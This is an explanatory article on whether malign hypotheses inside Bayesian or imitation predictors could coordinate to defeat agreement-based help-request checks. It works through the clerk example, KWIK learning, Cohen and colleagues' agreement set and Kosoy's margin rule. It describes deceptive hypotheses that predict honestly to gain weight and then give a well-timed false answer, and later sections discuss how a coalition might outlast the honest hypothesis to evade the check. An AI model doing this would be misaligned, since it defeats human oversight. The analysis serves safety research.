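# Whether malign hypotheses inside a Bayesian predictor could coordinate to pass agreement checks

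## Bayesian prediction, malign hypotheses and the idea of requiring agreement

A Bayesian predictor forecasts the next event in a sequence by considering many hypotheses, or candidate explanations, and weighting each one by how well it has forecast so far. Researchers in AI safety study such predictors as idealised models of learning machines, often with computer programs as the hypotheses. Some of those programs may describe agents with goals, and such agents could have a reason to forecast accurately for a long time and then falsely at a moment that suits them. One proposed defence is to let the predictor act only when its leading hypotheses agree, and otherwise have it ask a human. People debated, mainly in comment threads on the forum LessWrong in 2021, whether the malign hypotheses might defeat this defence by agreeing with each other.

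### Weights and Bayes' rule

A hypothesis, in this debate, is a program or model that assigns probabilities to the next observation or action, given everything that has happened so far. Before any data arrive, the predictor spreads its belief over the hypotheses, and the share that each one receives is its prior weight. Its posterior weight is the share it holds once the data are in. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. Multiply each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what actually happened, then divide by the total so that the shares again add up to 1:

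new weight of *h* = (old weight of *h* × probability *h* gave to the event) ÷ (the sum of these products over all hypotheses)

The true hypothesis is the one that matches the process actually generating the data. A benign hypothesis only tries to predict; it may be wrong, but never on purpose. A malign hypothesis predicts well in order to gain weight and then errs deliberately to influence the world. Strictly, the purpose belongs to the agents whom the program describes, not to the program. (Some writers use the word more loosely. Abram Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, applies "malign" to any hypothesis with catastrophic output, whether or not there is an agent in it.)

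Suppose a predictor watches a clerk approve or decline invoices so that it can take over the job. The clerk is the demonstrator, the human whom the predictor imitates and can consult. On routine invoices the clerk approves nine times in ten. The predictor has three hypotheses. The true one has a prior weight of 0.2 and gives approval a probability of 0.9 on routine invoices. A benign but useless one has a prior weight of 0.5 and treats every invoice as a coin flip. The malign one has a prior weight of 0.3 and matches the true one except on an invoice that has not come up yet.

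The clerk approves the first invoice. The three products are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. They sum to 0.70, and dividing each by this total gives the second column of figures below. The third column shows the weights after ten approvals in a row.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | After 1 approval | After 10 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 20.0% | 25.7% | 39.9% |
| Coin flip | 50.0% | 35.7% | 0.3% |
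| Malign | 30.0% | 38.6% | 59.8% |

The coin-flip hypothesis loses almost all of its probability. But the odds of the true hypothesis to the malign one are still two to three, and a thousand more routine invoices would not change that, because data shift the odds between two hypotheses only where their predictions differ.

### Three ways to turn weights into an answer

In the textbook method, the predictor averages the hypotheses' forecasts in proportion to their weights. Sterkenburg (2026) proves the standard guarantee for this method in *Solomonoff Induction*. Each forecast is scored by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so confident mistakes add a lot to the score. On any sequence, the predictor's total score exceeds that of any single hypothesis by at most the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's prior weight. The proof takes one line, because the average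 includes the hypothesis's probability multiplied by its prior weight and so can't be less than that product. For the true hypothesis in the clerk example, which has a prior weight of one fifth, the excess is at most about 2.3 bits in total, however long the predictor runs.

A cruder method, which takes less computation, is to follow the single heaviest hypothesis and ignore the rest. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, note that error bounds for averaging tend to grow with the logarithm of 1/*w*, where *w* is the prior weight of the truth, while bounds for the heaviest-hypothesis method tend to grow with 1/*w* itself. If the truth starts with a millionth of the weight, the bounds are about 20 and a million, constants aside. The same paper illustrates the gap with an extreme case in which many hypotheses of comparable weight copy the truth perfectly,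 except that each errs at one step, a different step for each. Every step then eliminates only one rival, so the truth gains little weight. A predictor that follows the heaviest hypothesis could make a long series of errors by following a different rival at each step, just when that rival errs.

The remaining method is an agreement rule, which lets the predictor answer only when enough of its hypotheses agree. Demski describes a version that he calls the consensus algorithm and says he had heard many people discuss. The predictor collects a finite list of hypotheses (the agreement set), such as the hundred with the most weight or all those with more than 0.01 percent of the weight. It outputs a prediction only if the hypotheses in the set agree on it. Otherwise, it asks a human for feedback (a help request), removes the hypotheses that the feedback proves wrong, and adds any others that now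 qualify. Demski leaves open how closely the hypotheses must agree. They might have to share a most likely option, or their probabilities might have to fall within a narrow range.

For each possible action, Cohen and colleagues' predictor finds the lowest probability that any member of the agreement set assigns to that action, and takes the action with that probability. When the members disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the predictor asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

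The guarantees for all these methods depend on realizability, the strong assumption that the predictor considers the true hypothesis and gives it positive prior weight. Cohen and colleagues adopt it as their first assumption but concede that it is infeasible in many real settings, since a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly.

### The universal prior and the agents it may contain

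One way to make the realizability assumption as mild as possible is to include every program as a hypothesis. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over all programs in which each additional bit of length halves a program's weight. The probability of a string of data is the combined weight of the programs that print it. With this universal prior, realizability requires only that some computation generates the data. Sterkenburg points out that this is still an assumption about the world.

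No computer can run the universal prior. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also produce a sequence by always choosing as the next bit one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor will never learn this sequence, so a predictor that learns every computable sequence, as the universal prior does, cannot itself be computable. The prior also depends on the programming language, because the language determines how long each program is. Translating between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits, but for any particular sequence, some pairs of languages give program lengths that differ by as much as one likes. Cohen and colleagues make their predictor computable by admitting only programs that run in linear time, but they offer no way to choose the language.

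In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that programs with agents inside them may make up a good part of this prior. Mark Xu (2020) explained the argument in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. A program that specifies simple physical laws and runs them for a very long time can be very short. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes is enough to specify a universe that gives rise to goal-directed beings, along with a rule for reading a string of bits out of it. His lower figures come from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Beings who evolved in such a universe could discover that their physics is simple. They could infer that programs simulating their universe influence the predictions of any civilisation that uses the universal prior, and that they could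 control part of those predictions by controlling the bits such a program reads out. If they wanted that influence, they would first have to work out what the other civilisation is observing and emit correct predictions of it. They could then emit a false prediction when an important decision depended on it. Xu argues that this plan adds nothing to the program's length, because the inhabitants arrive at it by reasoning and nobody has to write it into the program. This is his answer to the objection that a program which predicts well and later deceives must be longer than one which only predicts well.

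Not everyone accepts the argument. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) moved from scepticism to the view that it has no obvious logical flaw, but still guessed that the prior is probably not malign "in practice". How much weight such programs would hold is also disputed. But the difficulty does not depend on simulated civilisations, because it already arises in the clerk example.

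### One false answer, and what each method does with it

The eleventh invoice is for a large transfer to an unknown account. The clerk would almost certainly decline it, and the true hypothesis gives approval a probability of 0.01, while the malign hypothesis gives it 0.99. The agents that the malign hypothesis describes have been waiting for this payment, and they now use the weight they preserved by making ten honest predictions.

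A predictor that follows the hypothesis with the most weight approves with probability 0.99. One that averages approves with probability 0.40 × 0.01 + 0.003 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.99, or about 0.60. Even if the outcome on this invoice is the clerk's refusal, the averaging predictor's total excess score over the true hypothesis stays just under the 2.3 bits that the guarantee permits. The guarantee limits the sum of the errors but not when they occur, and a malign hypothesis can succeed with one well-timed error. Demski argues more generally that a prior can be close to optimal for prediction and still be unsafe for decisions, since rare errors can be catastrophic if an adversary selects them. In the set-up of Cohen and colleagues, an imitating predictor learns only from actions that the demonstrator chose. If an imitator of this kind averages its hypotheses and approves the transfer by itself,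 it observes no action by the clerk, so the malign hypothesis keeps its 60 percent weight.

In this example, the agreement rule applies to every hypothesis with more than 1 percent of the weight. The coin-flip hypothesis has fallen below that threshold, so the agreement set contains only the true hypothesis and the malign one. On a routine invoice, both give 0.9 to approval and 0.1 to refusal, so the lowest values add up to 1 and the predictor acts without asking. On the eleventh invoice, the lowest value for approval is 0.01, from the true hypothesis, and the lowest for refusal is also 0.01, from the malign one. These add up to 0.02, so the predictor asks the clerk with probability 0.98. Its chance of approving the transfer without asking is 1 percent, which is no higher than the probability the true hypothesis gives to approval.

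Suppose it asks, and the clerk declines. Bayes' rule then multiplies the true hypothesis's weight by 0.99 and the malign one's by 0.01. After rescaling, the true hypothesis rises to 98.2 percent and the malign one falls from 59.8 percent to 1.5. The attempt has led to a question to a human, and the malign hypothesis has lost nearly all its weight. The agreement rule is attractive because it achieves this without having to work out which hypothesis is malign, or whether any of them is. Demski argues that if at least one hypothesis on the list is benign and always right, the malign ones can only agree with it or break the consensus.

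### When the whole agreement set gives the same false answer

If a second malign hypothesis replaces the true one in the example and also assigns 0.99 to approving the transfer, the lowest probability for approval becomes 0.99 and the lowest for refusal becomes 0.01. These add up to 1, which leaves no probability for a help request, so the predictor approves the transfer. This is a joint false answer, meaning that every member of the agreement set gives the same deliberately wrong prediction at the same step.

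To pass the agreement check, the two malign hypotheses must deviate at the same step and make the same prediction there. If they deviated on different invoices, each would trigger a help request and lose most of its weight. The predictor would also ask for help if the clerk had more than two options and one hypothesis predicted approval while the other predicted payment by instalments. Malign hypotheses with separate plans would therefore mostly expose one another, so the agreement rule is at risk only if something makes their deviations match.

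Malign hypotheses could coordinate through shared goals. Programs that simulate the same physics but use different rules for reading bits out of it are separate hypotheses, yet they contain the same civilisation, so it is easy to mistake them for independent. In a 2021 comment under *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, Michael Cohen's critique of the 2016 post, Christiano imagines such a civilisation sending its chosen bits through many possible output channels at once, because it cannot tell which channel anyone reads. Every channel that works would then carry the same plan, without any bargaining, because only one party is involved.

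Agents with different goals would need acausal coordination, in which agents who cannot communicate act on reasoning about each other's decisions. For example, two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the railway station, each because the other would expect it. Xu considers a hundred simulated universes with equal influence and conflicting preferences. He suggests that their efforts need not cancel out, because each could exert its influence with a probability of 1 percent and otherwise do nothing, or they could trade acausally and form collectives that all push in one direction. Christiano, in the same comment, thinks it reasonably likely that such civilisations would strike bargains to avoid wasting resources in competition. It is less clear that they could. Wyeth lists coordination among the obstacles to the whole argument, because civilisations inside computable universes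 may find it hard to reason about each other.

Benign hypotheses can also agree on a wrong answer because their errors are correlated. If every invoice so far came from a known supplier, two benign hypotheses might both have learned the rule "approve whatever looks well formatted", and both would approve the transfer. Demski raises this problem for ensembles of neural networks. If a network is trained a hundred times from different starting points, the runs may all be safe or all be unsafe, because most of the doubt concerns the training method they share. An agreement rule cannot distinguish an innocent shared mistake from a conspiracy. The two differ in timing, since correlated errors occur wherever the hypotheses share a flaw, while malign hypotheses would choose the step at which a false answer benefits them most.

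The debate has produced three positions. Cohen and colleagues hold that a coalition of malign hypotheses of any size is harmless as long as the true hypothesis stays in the agreement set, because its disagreement alone forces a help request. Demski objects that the true hypothesis may be missing, or may drop out after rivals predict better by luck, and that the malign hypotheses could then coordinate on a wrong answer with no hypothesis left to contradict them. The third view, which a review posted beneath Xu's essay applies to confidence thresholds, is that coordination matters less than weight, because malign hypotheses may have so much more weight than the true one that any rule loose enough to let the predictor act at all would also let them win.

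## The case that one honest hypothesis can block any coalition

If one hypothesis in the agreement set keeps predicting correctly, the set can't agree on a false answer. Defenders of the agreement rule argue that, under stated assumptions, the set will always contain such a hypothesis, no matter how many malign hypotheses there are or how well they coordinate. The idea is older than the worry about malign hypotheses, and its earliest version has the simplest proof.

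### Learners that may say "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a framework, KWIK, in which a learner may decline to answer. An adversary chooses each question. The learner must either answer accurately or reply "I don't know", after which it sees the correct answer. One inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure. The learner may fail only with a small probability, and the number of "I don't know" replies must stay under a limit. The framework came out of reinforcement learning, where a program's own choices affect what data it sees next, so a guarantee that holds only for typical data is of little use.

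The simplest KWIK algorithm for a finite list of hypotheses is an agreement rule. It assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list and that the data contain no noise. If all the remaining hypotheses predict the same answer to a question, the learner gives that answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", receives the correct answer and removes every hypothesis that was wrong. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a list of *N* hypotheses allows at most *N* − 1 such replies.

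Li and colleagues illustrate this with the owner of a bar who wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 89 times to learn to predict what any of the 1,024 possible groups will do. Suppose the 89 false hypotheses coordinated to predict a quiet night when a fight was coming. The true hypothesis would still predict the fight, so the owner would say "I don't know", and the fight would then eliminate all 89 at once. The false hypotheses would last longer if they erred on different nights, but the owner would still never act on a false prediction.

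This caution can lead to a very large number of "I don't know" replies. A learner that may guess can learn some patterns in *n* yes-or-no variables with *n* + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need a number of "I don't know" replies that grows like 2^(*n*/2). For 40 variables, that means 41 mistakes compared with about a million replies. The elimination argument also fails when the data are noisy, because one chance event could eliminate the true hypothesis. Li and colleagues gave KWIK algorithms for some noisy problems but left a general method as an open question. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, later relaxed the assumption that the learner can represent the truth exactly.

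Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted guarantees of this kind for AI safety. Their 2016 agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, includes the problem of inductive ambiguity identification, which is to build a system that detects when its training data leave the right answer open and asks the user only then. They retell a parable about a neural network that was supposed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The Soviet tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the American ones on cloudy days, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Such a system would have detected that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and would have asked the user about them.

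Taylor and colleagues cite KWIK as a precedent for the kind of guarantee they want, that after a certain period the system makes no significant mistakes. They object that most methods for choosing when to ask assume either very simple hypotheses or test data that resemble the training data. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the written version of a talk on the same agenda, approaches the problem first through KWIK learning and then from a Bayesian view. The same remedy works against malign hypotheses, even though no hypothesis in the tank parable is trying to fool anyone.

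### The agreement set and its threshold

Cohen and colleagues allow the demonstrator to act at random, so the imitator can't eliminate hypotheses outright. If a clerk approves nine invoices in ten, nothing he does strictly refutes the hypothesis that he approves eight in ten. Their paper doesn't cite KWIK and credits its caution to a pessimistic reinforcement learner that Cohen and Hutter designed in 2020. Unlike earlier formal work on imitation, it doesn't assume that the world restarts after each episode. Their example is a software sales representative who emails potential clients and can't start the relationship over after a bad message. The imitator therefore has to keep learning while it acts.

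On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, michaelcohen (2021), in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, presented the paper as a way to bound what mesa-optimizers could accomplish. A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that pursues a goal of its own, so a malign hypothesis is a case of one. (The username belongs to Michael Cohen, the paper's first author.)

In place of a list of survivors, the imitator keeps posterior weights and a threshold α between 0 and 1. It ranks the hypotheses from heaviest to lightest. A hypothesis belongs to the agreement set if

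its weight ≥ α × (its weight + the combined weight of all hypotheses ranked above it)

With posterior weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01 and α = 0.05, the third hypothesis has 0.15 of a running total of 0.95, or about 16 percent, so it is included. The fourth has 0.04 of 0.99, or about 4 percent, so it is excluded, as is every hypothesis with less weight. Since the running total can't exceed 1, any hypothesis with a posterior weight of at least α is included. The set can't have more than 1/α members, because the *n*th-heaviest hypothesis can't have more than 1/*n* of the running total.

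The members' lowest probabilities then determine how often the imitator acts and how often it asks, as in the clerk example. Suppose there are two actions, *a* and *b*, and three members.

| Member | Probability of *a* | Probability of *b* |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Lowest** | **0.1** | **0.1** |

The imitator takes *a* with probability 0.1, takes *b* with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.8.

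Suppose the first member is the true hypothesis, and a thousand malign members join that all give their preferred action, *b*, a probability of 0.99. The minimum probability for *b* is still 0.1, because the true hypothesis assigns it that value. The minimum for *a* drops to 0.01, so the probability of a help request rises from 0.8 to 0.89. Adding members can never raise a minimum, so a coalition of any size can make the imitator less likely to take an action unaided but never more likely. As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action unaided.

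The total chance of *b* does go up, because the demonstrator sometimes chooses *b* too when asked. With the original three members it is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, compared with 0.1 if the demonstrator acted alone. In general, the total is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's probability, where θ is the probability of a help request at that step. The example reaches this limit. The imitator can therefore at most double the chance of an action at any step, and the factor shrinks to 1 as θ falls to 0.

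### Why the true hypothesis stays in the set

All of this depends on the true hypothesis keeping enough posterior weight to remain a member. With a random demonstrator, it can lose weight by chance, because a rival may happen to assign a higher probability to what the demonstrator did. Cohen and colleagues bound this risk by tracking the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior weight.

When the demonstrator acts, Bayes' rule changes the inverse as follows, where the average probability is the weighted average over all hypotheses:

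new inverse = old inverse × (average probability of the action ÷ true probability of the action)

The demonstrator picks each action with its true probability, so the expected new inverse is the sum of each possible new inverse times the true probability of the action that produces it. The true probabilities cancel, which leaves the old inverse multiplied by the sum of the average probabilities, and that sum is 1. (If the demonstrator never takes some action, the sum omits it and the expected inverse can fall.) When the imitator acts without asking, it updates nothing and the inverse stays the same. The inverse therefore never rises in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale.

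After the clerk approves ten invoices, the true hypothesis holds 39.9 percent of the weight, so the inverse of its weight is about 2.51. If the predictor then asks about the eleventh invoice, the suspicious transfer, the clerk declines with probability 0.99 and the inverse drops to about 1.02. With probability 0.01 he approves, and the inverse jumps to about 150, which leaves the true hypothesis with less than 1 percent of the weight. The expected value of the inverse is 0.99 × 1.02 + 0.01 × 150, which is still about 2.51. The true hypothesis can therefore lose nearly all its weight, but a jump in the inverse has to be rare in proportion to its size.

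A gambler in a fair game is in the same position. Someone who starts with one pound, can't go into debt and has no edge will reach 1,024 pounds with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024, however long the game lasts. Give the true hypothesis a prior weight *w* of 2^−20, about one in a million, and set α to 2^−30, about one in a billion. The inverse starts at 2^20 and would have to reach 2^30 before the weight fell to α. That is a factor of 1,024, so the chance of its ever happening is at most

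α ÷ *w* = 2^−30 ÷ 2^−20 = 2^−10, or about 0.1 percent

This agrees with the paper's theorem that the true hypothesis stays in the agreement set forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. The numbers also follow the paper's advice to set α a few orders of magnitude below *w*.

The bound covers the whole run, so the risk does not build up with each new decision. The derivation also assumes nothing about the rivals, whose probabilities would still add up to 1 in the average whether they were benign or malign, independent or perfectly coordinated. This is why the defenders think coordination is irrelevant. Evan Hubinger, another AI alignment researcher, suggested in the thread that malign hypotheses could cooperate by copying the true one perfectly until it dropped out of the set, and then all defect together. michaelcohen answered that he didn't see how they could push it out, since the inverse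 of its weight is a supermartingale. A rival can gain weight at the true hypothesis's expense only by predicting something different, and on average that doesn't increase its weight relative to the true hypothesis.

The calculation requires that the true hypothesis is in the prior and that whoever sets α has a decent estimate of *w*. If α were 2^−20, equal to *w*, the bound would be a worthless 100 percent. Cohen and colleagues admit they can offer no general guidance on estimating *w*. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* points out that an imitator avoids one obstacle to having the true hypothesis in its prior, because it can be bigger than the person it models, whereas a predictor of the whole world would have to model the computer it runs on.

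### What the theorems promise about requests and disasters

An imitator that asked at every step would be perfectly safe and perfectly useless, so the paper also has to show that help requests become rare. Its theorem on this bounds the sum of the cubes of the request probabilities over all time:

expected sum of θ³ ≤ *A* × α^−3 × (24/*w* + 12)

Here *A* is the number of available actions. A more basic theorem bounds the squared disagreement among the leading hypotheses on data that the predictor observes. The imitator observes the demonstrator only when it asks, which adds another factor of θ and turns the square into a cube.

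If the sum of cubes is finite, requests must become less frequent, but they need not stop. For example, if the request probability at step *t* were 1/√*t*, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and about 20,000 in the first hundred million.

With two actions, *w* = 2^−20 and α = 2^−30, the right-hand side comes to about 6 × 10^34. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an imitator that asks at every one of its first 6 × 10^34 steps, which is longer than any machine will run. Lowering α to 2^−40 would reduce the chance of losing the true hypothesis to one in a million, but it would also make the bound on requests about a billion times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence unfortunate and are unsure whether anyone can improve it.

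In practice, the imitator may ask for help far less often than the bound suggests. The paper simulates a travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and the agent says yes to each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. That makes 3^12 possible demonstrators, or about half a million. A client quits once the recommendations fit some other pattern a hundred times better than the client's own. With α = 10^−14, the imitator made about 487 help requests on average in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the theorem's bound for this set-up is around 2 × 10^50. However, every candidate in the simulation is a plain table of probabilities and none is malign, so the low number of requests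 is little evidence about coalitions.

The main theorem concerns unlikely events. Let *B* be some bad event within the first *t* steps, let *p* be its probability if the demonstrator had acted the whole time, and let *s* be the right-hand side of the request bound. The probability that *B* happens under the imitator while the true hypothesis stays in the set is at most

*t*²*s* ÷ [ln(*t*²*s*/27*p*) − 3 ln ln(1 + (*t*²*s*/*p*)^(1/3)/3)]³

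This bound goes to zero as *p* does, and the theorem holds however bad *B* is. It assumes that the environment and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way whether the human or the imitator chose it. The proof multiplies the factors, each at most 1 + θ, over all the steps. If the request probabilities along some course of events add up to 5, that course of events is at most e^5, or about 148, times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator.

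*B* might itself be a rare case in which the imitator asks far more often than usual, and allowing for this weakens the bound enormously. The bound shrinks only with the cube of the logarithm of 1/*p*. With the numbers above, even for a single step, the demonstrator's probability of causing *B* would have to be below about 1 in 10^(170 billion) for the bound to fall under 100 percent. The theorem therefore shows that this kind of protection is possible in principle, but it doesn't show that any system someone might build would have it. The two simpler facts matter more to the debate. The true hypothesis very probably stays, and while it stays, the imitator never takes an action unaided with a higher probability than the demonstrator would.

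### Kosoy's margin rule

Some help requests are unavoidable for any rule that lets a single dissenter block a prediction. Christiano showed this in the thread under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* with an example of *N* hypotheses, one true and the rest malign, and *N* decisions. At one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the malign hypotheses agree on the same catastrophic answer and only the true one dissents. At each of the others, a single malign hypothesis dissents and the rest are right. Because one hypothesis disagrees with the rest at every decision, and the dissenter may be the true one, the predictor has to ask for help every time. If all the hypotheses have equal weight, the number of requests is 1/*w*, or about a million for *w* = 2^−20.

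Cohen accepted the conclusion and added that his own bound is worse. He called the situation preposterous in the real world, because each early observation, even one as ordinary as the next paragraph of text, should eliminate a large fraction of the wrong hypotheses. If hypotheses holding half the weight mispredict at each step, twenty observations would raise the true hypothesis from one in a million to a substantial share. After that, the only wrong hypotheses left are those that predict well, and the important quantity is their weight relative to that of the true hypothesis.

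The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched a different rule in the same thread to bring the number of requests down. The sketch assumes that there are two possible answers, 0 and 1, and that every hypothesis is deterministic. It also makes four assumptions about safety:

- The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, a known number. The predictor discards every hypothesis below δ at the outset.
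- All malign hypotheses together have a prior weight of at most ε, also a known number.
- A predictor that used only non-malign hypotheses would be safe.
- Asking the user in place of giving a safe answer never makes things unsafe.

In the sketch, Kosoy concedes that δ and ε are hard to determine, asks for a formal justification of the third assumption, and says the fourth "can and should be questioned". A cruder version of the third assumption is that following any non-malign hypothesis at any moment is safe. In another comment, Kosoy calls this cheating, because a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one came from a different harmless hypothesis.

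At each step, the predictor adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and of those that predict 1. If one answer leads by more than ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts the other one, the predictor gives that answer. Otherwise it asks. The predictor never rescales the weights after eliminating hypotheses, so the total malign weight can never rise above ε, even if benign hypotheses drop out and the malign share of the surviving weight grows.

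Suppose that a malign bloc with the full weight ε coordinates perfectly and puts all of it on answer 1. For the predictor to answer 1, the benign weight on 1 plus ε must exceed the benign weight on 0 by more than ε. The ε terms cancel, so the predictor answers 1 only if the benign hypotheses already put more weight on 1 than on 0. Splitting its weight between the answers would only make the bloc's task harder. The predictor can also answer when all surviving hypotheses agree, which is safe because the true hypothesis never errs in this deterministic setting and is always one of the survivors.

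Suppose ε is 2^−10, or about 0.00098, and the surviving benign hypotheses on some invoice have a weight of 0.0110 for declining and 0.0105 for approving. The bloc raises the weight for approving to about 0.0115, which would reverse the benign decision under a simple majority. Under Kosoy's rule, the predictor asks instead, because approval leads by only about 0.0005, which is less than ε. According to Cohen, malign models can shift the outcome only by ε, which the margin already allows for.

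The number of requests follows from two stages. The predictor asks only when the two sides are within ε of each other, so the user's answer eliminates nearly half of the surviving weight as long as that weight is much larger than ε. Starting from 1, it takes about log₂(1/ε) requests to get down to the neighbourhood of ε. From then on, each request still eliminates at least one hypothesis, and each hypothesis has a weight of at least δ, so there can be only about ε/δ more requests. Kosoy's total is therefore roughly

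log(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε = 2^−10 and δ = 2^−20, this is 10 + 1,024 = 1,034 requests. Kosoy's count leaves out constant factors. A stricter count allows for slightly more than half the weight surviving each request. After ten requests, at most 2ε of the weight survives, which is enough for up to 2,048 hypotheses, so the strict limit is 10 + 2,047 = 2,057 requests.

Once the total weight of the surviving hypotheses falls to ε, neither side can lead by more than ε, and the predictor can answer only when all the survivors agree. Kosoy's rule then becomes the KWIK elimination rule. The margin reduces requests at the beginning, when the benign hypotheses have so much weight that the predictor can ignore a few hypotheses that disagree.

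### Unanimity compared with a margin

| | Unanimity among noise-free survivors (KWIK) | Lowest probability in the agreement set (Cohen and colleagues) | Lead of more than ε (Kosoy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | Deterministic | May act at random | Deterministic |
| Limit on malign weight | None | None | At most ε in total |
| Effect of one malign dissenter | Forces a help request | Raises the probability of a help request | None while the benign lead is large |
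| Bound on requests if the truth starts at 2^−20 | About 1 million | Sum of θ³ up to about 6 × 10^34 | About 2,000 |

The bounds use α = 2^−30 with two actions for Cohen and colleagues and ε = 2^−10 for Kosoy.

Under unanimity, malign hypotheses could hold 99.9 percent of the weight and still fail, provided the true hypothesis remains a member. The drawback is more interruptions, because any member can cause one. A margin reduces these interruptions, but it offers no protection once the malign weight exceeds ε, and it lets benign hypotheses outvote the true one. If benign hypotheses with a weight of 0.5 predict approval of an invoice and the true hypothesis is among those with a weight of 0.1 that predict refusal, Kosoy's predictor approves the invoice without asking, whereas a predictor requiring unanimity would have asked. That would be an innocent mistake, and the third assumption has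 to guarantee that such mistakes are tolerable.

Christiano agreed that Kosoy's sketch settles the number of requests when the human is deterministic. If the human acts at random, a malign hypothesis could deviate by shifting probabilities slightly, and Christiano expects the number to be something like (ε/δ)². In the example, that means about a million requests instead of a thousand. Cohen was a little more wary of the extension, since probabilities that shrink towards zero can still have an infinite sum. The saving also depends on ε/δ being modest, but Christiano gives significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more.

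Even so, evidence that malign hypotheses can bargain with each other would not change the answer Kosoy's rule gives, because the calculation already treats them as a single bloc with one plan. Cohen and colleagues' approach doesn't depend on whether they coordinate either, because it relies on the true hypothesis. In both cases, a joint false answer that fails also sets the coalition back, because one help request exposes every hypothesis that took part. michaelcohen remarks that simultaneous errors are easier on the operators, since errors spread over many moments take up more of the humans' time.

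In his 2021 reply to Demski's objections, Cohen made a broader claim. He argued that if a single malign hypothesis can derail a Solomonoff predictor, but a consensus predictor fails only when a supermajority of malign hypotheses share an aim, then the two differ in kind. Under his own rule even a supermajority wouldn't be enough, since 99 hypotheses out of 100 can't make the imitator act against the hundredth. The claim also covers a case the theorems don't, where the true hypothesis has dropped out and only malign ones are left. Those with separate plans would still expose one another unless they all had reason to give the same false answer at the same step.

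## The case that malign hypotheses could agree on the same false answer

An honest hypothesis in the agreement set can block any coalition, so the critics start from a scenario that Hubinger described in the thread under michaelcohen's post. A group of malign hypotheses starts with more prior weight than the true hypothesis and copies its predictions. Once the group holds so much of the posterior weight that the true hypothesis drops out of the agreement set, the malign hypotheses all make the same error, and the agreement rule doesn't limit how bad that error can be.

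### How a coalition could outlast the true hypothesis

Hubinger argued that cooperative hypotheses exist just as surely as uncooperative ones and should eventually outcompete them. Bayes' rule gives one reason to expect this. A malign hypothesis that errs while an honest one is still in the set causes a help request and loses most of its weight. The malign hypotheses that remain are therefore the ones that waited, whether or not they had a good reason to wait. michaelcohen replied that if cooperation doesn't arise naturally from simple physics, somebody has to write it into the program, and the extra length lowers the hypothesis's prior weight. Thirty extra bits would reduce that weight to about a billionth of what it would otherwise be.

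This kind of selection also acts only on predictions the hypotheses have already made. It can fill the set with hypotheses that delay giving a false answer, but it doesn't affect which false answer each would eventually give.

Copying by itself cannot push the true hypothesis out of a well-chosen set, because data don't change the relative weights of hypotheses that make the same predictions. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 2^−20 and a hundred malign copies have 2^−19 each. Once the data have eliminated everything else, the true hypothesis holds 1 part in 201, or about 0.5 percent of the weight. If the set consists of the hundred heaviest hypotheses, as in one version of the consensus algorithm in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, the true hypothesis ranks 101st and is excluded, so the malign copies can agree on a false answer and pass the check. Under the rule of Cohen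 and colleagues with α = 2^−30, 0.5 percent is about five million times the share the true hypothesis needs to stay in the set.

This holds for any number of copies. All the prior weights add up to 1, so perfect copies can never reduce the true hypothesis's share below its prior weight *w*, and they can't remove it if α is smaller than *w*. Copies lighter than the true hypothesis don't count, however many there are, because the rule compares a hypothesis only with those ranked above it. This fits michaelcohen's answer to Hubinger that the scenario never happens if α is low enough and doesn't take long if α is too high.

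So the coalition needs something else to remove the true hypothesis. If the demonstrator acts at random, bad luck could remove it, though the defenders bound that probability at α/*w*. The operators could also remove it themselves. One of the options michaelcohen listed for a malign model facing an honest one depends on the operators quietly raising α after the billionth help request. Or the true hypothesis may never have been in the prior.

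### What a joint false answer requires

Suppose the true hypothesis has dropped out. A joint false answer still has four requirements:

- No benign member of the set predicts correctly at that step, since one such member would force a help request.
- All the malign members err at the same step.
- They all give a high probability to the same output.
- Each of them expects a better outcome from the joint answer than from waiting.

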